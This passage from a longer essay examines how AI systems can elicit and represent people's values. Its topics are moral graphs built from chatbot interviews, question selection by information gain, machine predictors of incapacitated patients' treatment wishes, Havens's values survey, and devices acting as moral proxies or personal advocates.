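4. It asks what the participant, or the person they admire, paid attention to in that choice, and checks which of these things matter for their own sake.
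5. It writes a *values card*, with a title, a short summary and a list of the things to pay attention to. The participant can ask for changes.
6. The system looks for an existing card with the same meaning. If there is one, the participant sees that card and says how well it fits.

The researchers then connect the cards in a *moral graph*. GPT-4 writes a short story about somebody who moves from one value to another, such as a parent who starts out instilling discipline and decides that sparking curiosity is a better route to the same sense of achievement. Participants judge whether the person became wiser, and if most say yes, the researchers add an arrow from the first card to the second. They find the leading cards with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by their links. If people judge curiosity wiser than discipline, and some third value wiser than curiosity, the third value also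 gets some credit for the step from discipline to curiosity.

A sample of 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics, produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows, spending a median of 15 minutes each. About 97% of them arrived at a card, including people who began with a slogan about abortion. About 89% felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their card had ended up in a fair place in the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues also report that people had a clearer idea of what mattered to them afterward, which is the result one would hope for when people have never articulated their values.

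Participants also judged which cards would be wise to apply to the question they had chosen. They picked 38.2% of the cards from that question and 38.3% of those from other questions. The researchers take this as a sign that the cards apply to new situations. It could also mean that many cards are agreeable enough to suit nearly any situation, like the pleasant answers a model produced from random questionnaire scores in the study with Day.

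The researchers admit another weakness in the graph. GPT-4 writes each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and nobody yet knows how much a well-written story can sway people's votes.

### Choosing the next question

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write its own questions for each person, an approach they called *generative active task elicitation*. They gave 388 people five minutes each to state their preferences. Some wrote a paragraph, some labelled ready-made examples, and the rest answered GPT-4's questions, which were yes-or-no, open-ended or about invented borderline cases. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new questions on the same subject.

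One of the three subjects was when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 asked one participant about stealing from a large corporation that wouldn't notice the loss. The participant replied that stealing would be fine to feed a family but a problem if done to get back at the corporation. Few people would think to include that distinction in a paragraph about their views on theft.

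The interviews improved GPT-4's predictions on all three subjects, though not every method did so reliably. They beat the written paragraph in six of ten comparisons, and people found them no more tiring. On the bread questions, the groups were too small to show that interviews were better than paragraphs. Paragraphs had an obvious weakness on the question of which email addresses a website should accept. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu".

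In this study, GPT-4 had instructions to ask informative questions, but it didn't calculate which question would be most informative. Newer systems do. Suppose a machine thinks the grandfather follows one of four rules, all equally likely: the children take turns, the younger child gets the toy, whoever had it first keeps it, or the child with the worse day gets it. Its uncertainty, H, is 2 *bits*, because two perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions would settle the matter. The value of a question is the uncertainty it should remove:

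Gain = H(before) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

Asking him "How do you decide?" gives no information, because he would say "taking turns" whichever rule he followed. It would be better to ask, "The younger one had the toy first, but the older one has had a terrible day. Who gets it?" Under two of the rules the younger child gets the toy, and under the other two the older child does. Either answer leaves two rules, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the gain is 2 − (½ × 1 + ½ × 1) = 1 bit. One more question of this kind would identify his rule.

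*BED-LLM* (2025) applies this approach to ordinary language models without retraining them. The system starts with a range of beliefs about what it is meant to learn, such as a user's preferences, and revises them after each answer. The survey system that Xu and colleagues built chooses questions by what they should reveal about the person's other answers. By that standard, asking which of two possible rules the grandfather followed would be pointless if both always led to the same verdict.

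The calculation can find the grandfather's rule only if that rule is on the list it starts from. If he really favours whichever child reminds him of his late brother, and the list leaves that out, the machine will settle on the wrong rule, however efficiently it works. The method also assumes that he would decide a real quarrel the same way he decides an imaginary one.

Longer interviews may not solve this. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) covers ten subjects, including a person's fears, blind spots and conflicts between values, and concludes that interviews reveal traits but not "decision policies", the ways people decide in particular cases. A model might learn that the grandfather is patient and soft-hearted but still be unable to predict who would get the toy.

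### Whose words end up on the card

An interviewer who helps people put their values into words also chooses some of those words. Klingefjord and colleagues print a full conversation between a chatbot and a Christian woman who began by writing that abortion is murder. When the chatbot asked about a difficult decision of her own, she recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She said that she had been scared and worried and hadn't thought through the outcome, and that she now tried to think of how others would feel.

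The chatbot gave her a card titled "Religious Adherence". The card lists "feelings of loyalty and blessing", though she had used neither word, and leaves out her fear and her concern for other people. She said it was exactly right, as long as the user was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot explained that the card was specific to her and asked again, but she refused. When it asked a third time, she answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value and did not offer a new version of the card.

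This was one conversation, and much stronger models have since replaced the one that conducted it. A better interviewer would have changed the card, but it would also be more persuasive. The woman objected because the card clashed with a conviction she could state clearly. Someone with a vaguer sense of what mattered to her, like the woman who felt uneasy after calls with her sister, might have accepted "loyalty and blessing".

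The usual reply is that no way of asking is neutral. A blank page favours whatever is easy to put into words, as the poster study showed, and a questionnaire limits people to the items its designers thought of. If every method shapes the answer, it makes little sense to reject interviews for doing so. It is more useful to check whether people still endorse the result later, when the interviewer's phrasing no longer influences them. In the poster study, the problem appeared only in a later check, not in the women's ratings on the day. Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants afterwards what they thought of their cards, but report no check weeks later.

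Even a later check can't show whether the interview uncovered a value the person already held or gave them a new one. The people who wrote essays against their own opinions came to believe what they had written and thought they had always believed it.

Li and colleagues looked for signs that GPT-4's questions had changed people's preferences and found none. But they compared people who had answered the questions with people who had only written a paragraph about the same subject. Both groups had put their preferences into words, so the comparison couldn't show how doing so affects those preferences.

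A stronger test would record what people say before the interview, then randomly assign them to interviewers who suggest different words. If people who started with similar statements ended up with similar cards regardless of interviewer, the interviewers probably found values that were already there. If the cards followed the interviewers' suggestions, and people in both groups still stood by them a month later, the interviewers had helped to create the values. One would expect the first result from people like the woman who walks her guests home and the second from people like the expectant couple. The couple may be glad of the help, as long as the interviewer doesn't tell them they held these values all along.

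## Patients who can no longer speak for themselves

Researchers can check whether someone still stands by a value a month later only if she can answer. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient who can't. S, a 26-year-old married woman, has a cardiac arrest at home, and the lack of oxygen severely damages her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. Her doctors ask the family whether to continue treatment or let her die. S left no written instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

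Families often have to decide whether a patient should receive life-sustaining treatment. According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, at least 70% of deaths in American intensive care units follow a decision to withhold or withdraw it, and only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves.

Many Western countries follow roughly the same steps. If the patient wrote an *advance directive*, a document setting out what treatment she would want if she lost the ability to decide, doctors follow it. If she didn't, a proxy (also called a surrogate), usually her next of kin, has to choose what she would have chosen, a standard called *substituted judgment*. When nobody knows enough about her wishes, the proxy chooses whatever seems best for her.

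*Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits substituted judgment into the question of what the patient would decide in her present circumstances if she could, and the moral claim that other people ought to do what she would have decided. A machine's prediction could help answer the question, but it can't establish the moral claim.

### What relatives know

Most people never write an advance directive, so relatives usually make the treatment decisions. To test how well relatives predict a patient's wishes, researchers describe hypothetical situations, such as a coma with little chance of recovery, to a patient who can still decide. She says which treatments she would want, and her relative separately predicts her answers.

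Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies of how well proxies predict patients' treatment choices, with 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies. The proxies were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had picked them for the role or had already discussed treatment with them. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71%, with a range from 33% to 100%. But at least two of the studies it covers found that hearing the patient talk about her wishes or values helped.

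These percentages can make proxies look better informed than they are, because on some questions nearly everybody wants the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, proxies predicted with 96% accuracy whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, so a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have scored 97.5%. Proxies identified one of the five patients who would have refused the drug. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from −0.02 to 0.18 across the study's four scenarios.

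*Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto and colleagues, 2001) tested whether written directives help proxies predict what patients would want. The study involved 401 outpatients aged 65 or older and the proxies they had chosen, mostly spouses and children. All the proxies predicted their patient's wishes about four treatments in nine illnesses. One group did this without any help, while the other four first read a directive the patient had filled in. For two of these groups, the directive listed the patient's choices in particular medical situations, and for the other two it described the patient's values. One group of each kind also discussed the directive with the patient.

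None of the four groups made significantly better predictions than the unaided proxies, for any illness or treatment. When the patient had no directive before the study, though, discussing one made the pair more comfortable and more confident that the proxy understood.

The failure of the values directive is easier to explain. Like the ratings in the family-practice survey, such a directive can show that a patient values both a long life and comfort, but not which the patient would put first when the two conflict. It is more surprising that patients' choices about particular situations didn't help either. Perhaps the proxies read them but kept answering from their own picture of the patient, or perhaps the patients' answers varied from one form to the next.

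### Wishes that change

Patients' answers vary over time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites an earlier review in which most patients' end-of-life preferences were stable, but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, found more change in 25 newer studies covering 5,711 patients. In ten of them, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once.

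Murali and colleagues attribute the difference to how often researchers questioned patients. The earlier reviews relied on studies that asked only twice, a short time apart. In the better newer studies, the share of patients who changed their minds was about 7 percentage points higher with each extra round of questions. Study length made no clear difference.

Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency. Suppose a woman's wishes never change, but she ticks the wrong box one time in ten. If researchers ask her twice, there is an 18% chance that her answers differ. If they ask seven times, the most in any of these studies, the chance of at least one change is 52%. But carelessness probably doesn't explain all the changes, because they were also associated with hospital stays, distress and misunderstandings about the illness.

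Murali and colleagues found no difference in stability between people's broad goals and their views on particular treatments. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, which tracked frail older people for 24 weeks, reports more mixed results. The importance they gave to being comfortable was stable in 86% of them, but the importance they gave to extending life was stable in only 61%. Decisions like the one about S depend heavily on how much importance the patient gives to extending life.

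### Predicting from people like the patient

Since relatives guess so poorly, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, asked how well someone could predict a patient's wishes without knowing the patient. They used opinion surveys to make a crude rule. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and doesn't want it otherwise.

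On scenarios from earlier studies of proxies, the rule was right 78.5% of the time, even though it makes the same prediction for every patient. The proxies, who had known the patients for years, were right 78.4% of the time. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than the rest.

Two methods with the same score can be wrong about different patients. In one survey, 75% of Americans said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. If 100 such patients were split the same way, the rule would withhold treatment from all of them, which would be right for 75 and wrong for the 25 who would want it. Relatives who were right about 60 of the first group and 15 of the second would also score 75%, but only ten patients who wanted to live would lose treatment, instead of all 25.

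A better predictor would distinguish between patients. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed the *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey large numbers of people about their background, health, attitudes and experiences, and about which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then find which characteristics go with which choices. In an example from the 2007 paper, a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease develops pneumonia. If 90% of similar men would refuse antibiotics, his doctors have good evidence that he would too.

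Starke, Schopp and colleagues built the first such predictor to use machine learning in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted these choices more accurately than the participants' own partners did, and the best was 70.6% accurate. The study covered only one yes-or-no decision about an imagined situation.

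### A model trained on the patient's own words

Earp and colleagues proposed a *personalized* patient preference predictor, or P4. Engineers would take a language model already trained on a huge amount of general text and train it further, or *fine-tune* it, on one person's emails, blog posts, medical records and questionnaire answers. They could give the medically relevant text more weight by repeating it during training. Doctors could then ask the model what the patient would want, how sure she would be and how much say she would give her family.

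In S's case, a predictor that uses population data might find that most young women like her would refuse the feeding tube, but a P4 that uses her own writing might find that she would likely want it.

The proposal still had no full prototype or formal test when its proponents answered their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026). They are encouraged by an experiment in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people at length and had language models answer a social survey on their behalf. The models were about 85% accurate, which Earp and colleagues say would be much better than most human proxies.

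But the 85% is the model's agreement with a person divided by that person's agreement with herself two weeks later. If she repeats 80% of her own answers and the model matches 68% of them, the model scores 68/80, or 85%. The proxies' 68% is not adjusted this way, so the two figures measure different things. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, adds that the models in this experiment were given the interview when they answered, whereas a P4 would have to learn from years of emails through fine-tuning.

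Newer prototypes learn from people who can still answer questions. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a prototype that gives a person scenarios, infers how she trades off longevity, comfort, independence and the burden on others, and shows her which of these led to each suggestion. An early version agreed with participants 86.7% of the time. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people train an AI agent to act as their proxy, and recorded how they coped and what features they asked for. Participants in both projects could say when they disliked a suggestion.

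### Can a prediction carry the weight of a person's word?

Even if a future predictor were right about patients' wishes 95% of the time, it isn't obvious that doctors should treat its output as they treat an advance directive.

A directive is evidence of what the patient wants, but it is also a decision that she was entitled to make. Her sister can't vote for her, even if she can predict her vote in every election. A speaker at a conference of the Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law (2025) objected to the P4 on similar grounds, arguing that autonomy is valuable for more than getting one's preferences satisfied. This seems right, but the objection applies equally to S's husband and parents, because S made no decision and anyone who speaks for her now is guessing.

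Other critics object that a predictor ignores the patient's reasons. On a strong version of this view, a decision made for her should draw only on considerations that she took into account or would have. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody holds relatives to this standard. If Grandpa has told his family that he doesn't want treatment if he is in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, they can respect that without knowing why, and many patients can't explain their preferences anyway.

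The reply works for Grandpa because he stated the preference himself. His reasons matter more when the situation differs from the one he described. He might have refused a ventilator because his brother spent four months on one before dying. If his doctors expect him to need one for only three days, that reason may not apply. A machine that has learned only that he refuses ventilators would get this wrong.

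A P4 could also give reasons for its predictions. Earp and colleagues imagine one citing a 1990 email in which a man named John, upset that a friend's father couldn't communicate after a stroke, said he would never want to be kept alive like that. Marchegiani replies that the family should then read the email themselves. They could see how old it is and who received it, and judge whether John was writing in a moment of distress, whereas fine-tuning removes these details. She proposes a *patient preference retriever*, which would search a patient's writings and show the relevant passages word for word, sorted into those for and against the treatment.

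Another objection is that prediction treats the patient as a type. S may be a young married woman, but she didn't choose to be represented by young married women. Relatives often reason from types too ("he's a religious man, he'd want everything done"), though they can usually also draw on other knowledge of the patient.

Data about groups of patients can also perpetuate past injustices. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of cultural differences and partly because of historical mistrust. A predictor trained on such records might infer that a Black patient wants resuscitation, even though the pattern partly reflects other people's distrust of hospitals.

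The P4 was meant to answer this objection by using the patient's own words. According to Marchegiani, it does so only if those words are relevant to the decision. Otherwise the model relies on patterns from its general training, which makes it a population predictor again. The output may still sound like the patient, and her family could easily mistake the style for evidence of what she wanted.

Even with perfect data, developers would have to choose what to predict. The team behind a resuscitation tool wrote on a BMJ blog that they could train it to predict, among other things, the resuscitation order in a patient's file, the order she would have wanted, or the one she and her doctor would have agreed on. Earp and colleagues want a P4 to find the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even when she would have chosen something else. For example, they wouldn't withhold intravenous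 drugs from a patient because she had a morbid fear of needles.

This is sensible, but it needs a normative assumption about which of her choices are mistakes. It also undermines the accuracy figures, because the tests score a predictor against what people say they would choose. A predictor that correctly discounted the fear of needles would be marked wrong.

A patient can settle much of this by authorizing the use of a prediction in advance. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested in 2007 that people could state on a directive whether they would rather have a proxy or the predictor decide. Earp and colleagues welcome a later suggestion that a P4 draft a person's directive while she can still correct it. If she reads the draft, changes two answers and signs it, she has endorsed the values in it, so they are no longer merely inferred.

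Even without her authorization, the family may want the information. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced proxies supported predictors, but a main theme was that proxies should decide how to use them. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that families and doctors could be morally or even legally obliged to follow an accurate predictor, when they might otherwise have decided based on what was best for the patient.

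### A patient who never thought about it

At 26, S may never have thought about feeding tubes. Much older patients often haven't decided what treatment they would want either. *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity* reports that in some studies 12% to 42% of patients favoured no particular life-sustaining treatment or had not formed a preference, because nobody had explicitly discussed the alternatives with them.

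If S never considered whether she would want the tube, she had no reasons for a predictor to ignore. The objection about types gets stronger, since she left no statement to weigh against the statistics. Marchegiani's retriever would search her emails and find nothing on the subject, which would at least accurately reflect that she had no view.

Earp and colleagues think a P4 could do more than that by inferring the underlying structure of someone's preferences from everything she wrote. Sometimes this is plausible. If S told friends for ten years, on many subjects, that life is sacred and nobody should give up on it, a machine could extend that value to a decision about a feeding tube, much as people extend Macron's cousin's values to scorpions. No single email would show what S would want, so a retriever searching for remarks about treatment might miss the pattern.

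But S may have cared about staying alive for her parents and also about never being a burden to her husband, without ever ranking one above the other. In that case, what she would have decided may depend on who asked her and how. *Patient preference predictors revisited* points out that efforts to build ever more personalized predictors assume that patients have true preferences for the machine to approximate. If S had no true preference about this decision, more data wouldn't bring a predictor closer to one.

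Her doctors could get some idea of which case they were in. They could put the question to the P4 in several wordings, and if its answers conflicted, they should disregard them. If the answers agreed, they could put the same question to a second model, trained on the emails of another woman of the same age and background. If the second model gave the same answer, S's own writing might have contributed very little to the P4's answer. In that case, a survey figure, labelled as one, would be more honest than a reply in her voice. The family would then have to decide mainly on what seems best for her.

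### What carries over to everyday machines

The trial by Ditto and colleagues gives reason to doubt that writing down one's values will let others act on them. If a page about a patient's values didn't help her own husband or children, a similar page might not help an AI shopping assistant either.

Directives are harder to get right than most everyday instructions, however, because they describe a future illness the writer has never had and have to work when she can no longer explain them. Someone who tells an assistant that she likes to support local farmers can be vague at first, because she is there to correct it. If the first fruit basket it orders costs twice what she expected, she can tell it that she didn't mean at any price.

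The case for predictors carries over even less well. Earp and colleagues answer many objections by comparing the P4 with the alternatives. For S, those are two sets of relatives who disagree, and a machine that is right 70% of the time may well be better. But the man who works seventy hours a week can still answer for himself, so the same accuracy wouldn't justify an assistant filling his Saturdays without asking him.

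## The argument for stating your values before machines assign them

The man who works seventy hours a week can still say what he wants done with his Saturdays. Havens thinks he should work out his answer before an assistant starts filling them. Havens makes the case piecemeal, in interviews, articles and talks. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. Devices and online services already measure people's values from their outward behaviour.
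2. Without people's own account of what they think and feel, these systems get their values wrong or miss what those values mean to them.
3. People can identify, test and codify what they value.
4. Machines could act on values that people have codified.
5. If people don't do this first, algorithms will assign values to them, and in time people will have no preferences of their own making.

He concludes that people should codify their values now, and he also gives a reason that doesn't depend on AI. He told Beard that, according to research in positive psychology (the study of what makes lives go well), people become less happy when they don't live by their values.

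### Twelve values and a week of evenings

Havens calls his method Values by Design. He and the psychologist Margaret Kern created a survey for it, which readers can try at home:

1. Rate from 1 to 10 how important each of twelve values is in your life: family, work, health, nature, spirituality, security, achievement, material things, helping others, good times, education and culture, and time balance.
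2. Every evening for a week or two, rate how much of the day you spent on each. A whole day outdoors gives nature a 10, and a day off gives work a 0.
3. Average the evening scores and compare them with your first ratings.

Suppose the man who works seventy hours tries it for a week. Four of his twelve values might look like this:

| Value | Importance | Evening scores, Monday to Sunday | Average | Difference |
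|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 10 | 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 5, 8 | 3 | −7 |
| Health | 7 | 3, 0, 3, 0, 3, 7, 5 | 3 | −4 |
| Education and culture | 3 | 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 4, 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Work | 6 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 8, 5 | 9 | +3 |

Havens would tell him not to feel judged. He can change how he spends his time, or he can change his ratings. Neither the scores nor his behaviour can settle his friends' disagreement about how much he values work, but he has now seen the gap and can say who is right.

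Fifty people tried the survey for three weeks. Havens said in his 2018 talk that participants got an email each evening asking for their scores. He gave the example of someone who rates nature at 9 but turns out to have lived by that value at only 3. Participants told him that nobody had ever suggested they could track their values, and that rating all twelve together showed them which they put first.

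People seem to have found the exercise interesting, but Havens describes no comparison group. Without one, even a clear rise in well-being couldn't show that naming values caused it. He likens the evening reflection to a gratitude exercise, which might cheer people up whatever they wrote down. The trial also couldn't test his claims about AI, because no machine acted on the ratings. To test those claims, researchers would have to check whether a system with people's ratings served them better than one that only observed their behavior.

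The list is also an odd mixture. Havens credits it to Schwartz in the talk, but he told Beard that he and a friend with a PhD in positive psychology drew it from several studies. Family and work are parts of life more than values in Schwartz's sense. A woman might rate work at 9 because she loves her job, or because it pays for her mother's care.

### Hours are a poor measure of importance

Havens asks readers to write down ten values and suggests honesty as an example. Honesty takes no time, so someone who has told the truth all day can't say how many hours she spent on it. A man who cares a lot about security may install a smoke alarm one afternoon and not think about it again for years.

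People also spend many hours on things because they have to. A single mother with two jobs might score work at 10 and family at 2 every night, even though she took the second job so that her children could stay at their school.

In the talk, Havens asks a broader evening question, whether people lived by each value that day, and says he wasn't being very strict about the empirical side. With this question, the mother can give family a 9. But that score is only her opinion of herself, so it no longer checks her first rating against anything else.

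It might be better to ask each evening whether two of the values had conflicted, and which one she had chosen. On most days there would be no conflict. But if she turned down an extra shift one night to see a school play, that would be better evidence of how she ranks family and money than a month's record of her hours.

### What machines miss by watching

Havens complained to Beard that systems relied solely on outward behaviour. This is less true now, because people tell chatbots how they feel, often at length, and a model can draw on that without a survey. But a month of chats with Day left out things people took for granted, and no amount of watching can rule out the contrary tea lover. Machines need something more from people, though it is less clear that they need a list of values in advance.

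*Excerpt, Heartificial Intelligence* illustrates both points with a fictional scene set in 2037, in which Havens's son Richard programs ethics into robots at a laboratory. Richard would rather have robots learn values by watching people, since programmers would have to translate any written values into code anyway. He is using a mechanical cat to test a kitchen robot called Spat, after a colleague has removed all the meat from the fridge. When the cat paws at Spat, the robot fills a bowl with cat food. Then the recipe calls for chicken, and Spat puts the cat in the hot pan.

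Spat had apparently learned that people feed cats, but not that they would object to eating them. This counts against learning from observation alone. But the owner's twelve ratings wouldn't have saved the cat either, because a 9 for nature doesn't rule out cooking a pet, and hardly anyone asked to list ten values would think to mention it. A phone call to the owner would have been enough to prevent the mistake.

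### What a word like "honesty" settles

Richard's objection to written values is much weaker now that language models can take a statement in plain English. Working out what the statement requires is harder. Suppose a woman tells her assistant that honesty is a 10 for her and asks it to sell her car. Does the assistant have to mention a scratch that the buyer hasn't noticed? Can it describe someone who only asked for photos as another interested buyer? If the buyer asks for the lowest price she would take, can it refuse to answer? Her equally honest neighbour might answer all three differently.

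Havens accepts that people understand the same value in different ways, and told Beard that this was the point. But a machine that has only the word for a value and her rating of it can't determine how she understands it.

Numbers don't help as much as one might expect. The man in the table rated family at 10 and work at 6. Suppose his brother's birthday dinner clashes with a client meeting. His assistant multiplies each rating by how much it thinks is at stake, on a scale from 0 to 1:

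- Dinner: 10 × 0.3 = 3.0
- Meeting: 6 × 0.8 = 4.8

The meeting scores higher. If the assistant knew that the brother had just separated from his wife, it might put the dinner at 0.5, and the dinner would then score higher, 5.0 to 4.8. The man supplied the 10 and the 6, but the assistant's own guesses determined the result, so it is still assigning him values, though in smaller parts.

A longer statement, with reasons and examples, would leave less to guess but take longer to write, and developers hope to keep the process short. *Towards an End-to-End Personal Fine-Tuning Framework for AI Value Alignment* (Watson, Viana and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that would turn a user's stated values into a portable token. An AI system could use the token to load a model adjusted to that person, so a guest could prepare a hotel's AI before she arrived. Watson and colleagues expect the fine-tuning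 process to take 30 minutes at most.

In *Personal-Values Alignment Tech*, Sosebee (2026) calls aligning AI with individual values a largely unsolved problem. A developer could put a person's values in the model's instructions or train the model on them. Either way, Sosebee thinks a second system would have to keep the model aligned with that person.

### Devices as moral proxies

Havens explains how machines would use codified values by borrowing the idea of a moral proxy from the engineer and philosopher Jason Millar. A moral proxy makes decisions on someone else's behalf, as a relative does for an unconscious patient. Millar (2015) argues in *Technology as Moral Proxy* that devices can do this too.

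One of Millar's examples is Jane, who has a defibrillator in her chest that shocks her heart whenever its rhythm becomes dangerous. It once saved her life with seven series of shocks, the first of which felt like a kick from a horse. While the device is on, it carries out a decision to resuscitate her. If she later decides against resuscitation but can't turn it off herself, it will carry out somebody else's decision. Millar therefore thinks that engineers have an ethical duty to include a switch, and that patients should have as much control over it as reasonably possible.

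In another example, Steve is in a self-driving car on a mountain road when a child trips in front of a narrow tunnel. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill Steve. If Google has programmed the car always to protect its passenger, the car acts as Google's proxy, even though Steve might think he ought to risk his life for a child. Millar considers it paternalistic to leave Steve out of the decision, even if the car does what he would have chosen. For the same reason, a value that a machine assigns to someone can be objectionable even when it is correct.

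Havens told Beard he imagines a car that reads his values as he walks towards it and adjusts its driving to match, within local law. Such a car might let an Orthodox Jewish family use the fast lane to get home before the Sabbath.

But other people use the road too. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) asks whether such a machine should act for its user or for the designers and regulators who can control many machines at once. She points out that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if that person had the right to make it. Steve may risk his own life, but the family isn't entitled to the fast lane, which would slow down if everyone with a good reason used it.

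Personal settings can even leave everyone worse off by their own standards. Thoma cites Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who argue that each driver might choose a selfish setting although all of them would prefer a world where everyone chose an altruistic one. Suppose the selfish setting cuts its owner's yearly risk of death by 1 in a million but adds a total of 3 in a million to other drivers' risks. Each driver is safer choosing it, whatever the others do. But if they all choose it, each driver's risk falls by 1 in a million from their own setting and rises by 3 in a million from everyone else's, leaving it 2 in a million higher than if nobody had chosen it. Drivers would therefore need a common rule even if they had all codified their values perfectly.

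Thoma's main concern is attitudes to risk, which are missing from Havens's list. Suppose one route to the airport always takes 50 minutes, while another takes 40 minutes nine times in ten and 100 minutes one time in ten, for an average of 46. A traveller on her way to her sister's wedding may sensibly take the 50-minute route. A company running a million cars would save an average of four minutes a trip by sending everybody the other way. Thoma argues that each choice is reasonable for the person or company making it, so someone has to decide whose point of view should determine the car's route.

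### Statements that go out of date

A written statement can also keep a machine acting on values its owner no longer holds. The woman who took in her late sister's six-year-old would have rated her career a 10 the year before. An assistant that still used that rating would book a late meeting during the school concert. This is a form of the reward lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe.

Whole societies change what they value too. Sustainability emerged as a value in the 20th century, partly in response to environmental damage. Someone who wrote down her values in 1930 would probably have left it out, and a machine still following her list would not take it into account.

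Havens lets people revise their ratings at the end of his exercise, but it is hard to decide who should revise them after that. If the assistant updates the woman's statement whenever her behaviour changes, it is inferring her values again, and anything that influences her behaviour will end up in the statement. If it leaves the updates to her, she may never make them.

The assistant could instead keep her old statement, point out that her behavior no longer matches it, and ask her why. Suppose she said last year that work came first, but she has left the office at five every day since March. She might reply that the child matters more to her now, or that she is exhausted and wants her career back. The assistant couldn't predict her answer from her working hours alone.

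### Who has the time, and who sees the answers

If the evening ratings take three minutes, three weeks of them take about an hour. That is easy for someone with free evenings but harder for the single mother with two jobs, and someone with dementia may not manage it at all. Most people would probably skip the ratings, as most skip the settings on their feeds. Machines would assign them values anyway, and companies could tell them that they had had the chance to state their own.

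In his talk, Havens describes a free Wi-Fi stand in London whose terms required users to give up their first-born child. About 60 people accepted. Audiences often tell him it was the users' own fault, and he asks whether anyone would call this consent. Havens is talking about terms of service, but by the same reasoning, a person who never fills in a values survey hasn't agreed to whatever a machine assumes about her.

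People who do fill in the survey take a different risk, because their answers reveal their weaknesses as well as their values. Gorman and Armstrong worry more about exposing the weaknesses. The man's seven-point gap between how much family matters to him and how he lives, for example, shows an advertiser what he feels guilty about, and the advertiser could use that guilt to sell him an expensive family holiday.

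Havens knows from his years in public relations how much a company can do with small pieces of data. He points out that someone who likes a certain kind of boot probably likes being outdoors. He therefore ties his proposal to control of personal data. He told Beard that people could keep their data in a personal cloud and decide who may see which parts and when. He prefers to ask what is theirs to reveal, rather than the usual privacy question of what they have to hide. A gay teenager, for example, should be the one to tell his parents he is gay, before an algorithm at school reveals it to everyone else.

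In *While We Remain*, Havens (2018) tells a story in which this kind of control fails. Christine, who suffers from depression, has an AI agent that guards her data and interrupts any offer that goes beyond what she has agreed to share. She disables it to get some free books, overriding her own codified wishes. Her son worries that she will now get adverts aimed at depressed old people. He calls his brother, her friend and her pastor, and because she had earlier agreed that they could step in, they arrange to join her for lunch.

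### Advocates that learn as they go

Several recent proposals would leave much of this work to a personal AI advocate, an agent that represents one person in dealings with companies, officials and other people's agents. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* describes one in detail. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The advocate would learn about its user through conversations, adjustable settings and experience, and would change as she changed. It might learn things that hardly anyone would put in a statement of values, for example that she tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not Sundays, or that she would share a car to work if it added less than ten minutes.

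Others have similar plans. Obadia (2026) sets out a British research programme in which AI agents would represent people faithfully and keep adjusting to their preferences. Gwern's *Guardian Angels* proposes a personal model that would ask its user questions to learn her values and imitate them. The aim is to amplify the user instead of replacing her.

Krier wants users to have complete control over the profile their advocate builds, and suggests that governments could pay for basic advocates for poorer people, much as they pay for public defenders. This would help with the cost, but people would still have to find time to talk to their advocates. Krier also admits that the hardest part is designing an agent that is mostly aligned with its user and showing that it is.

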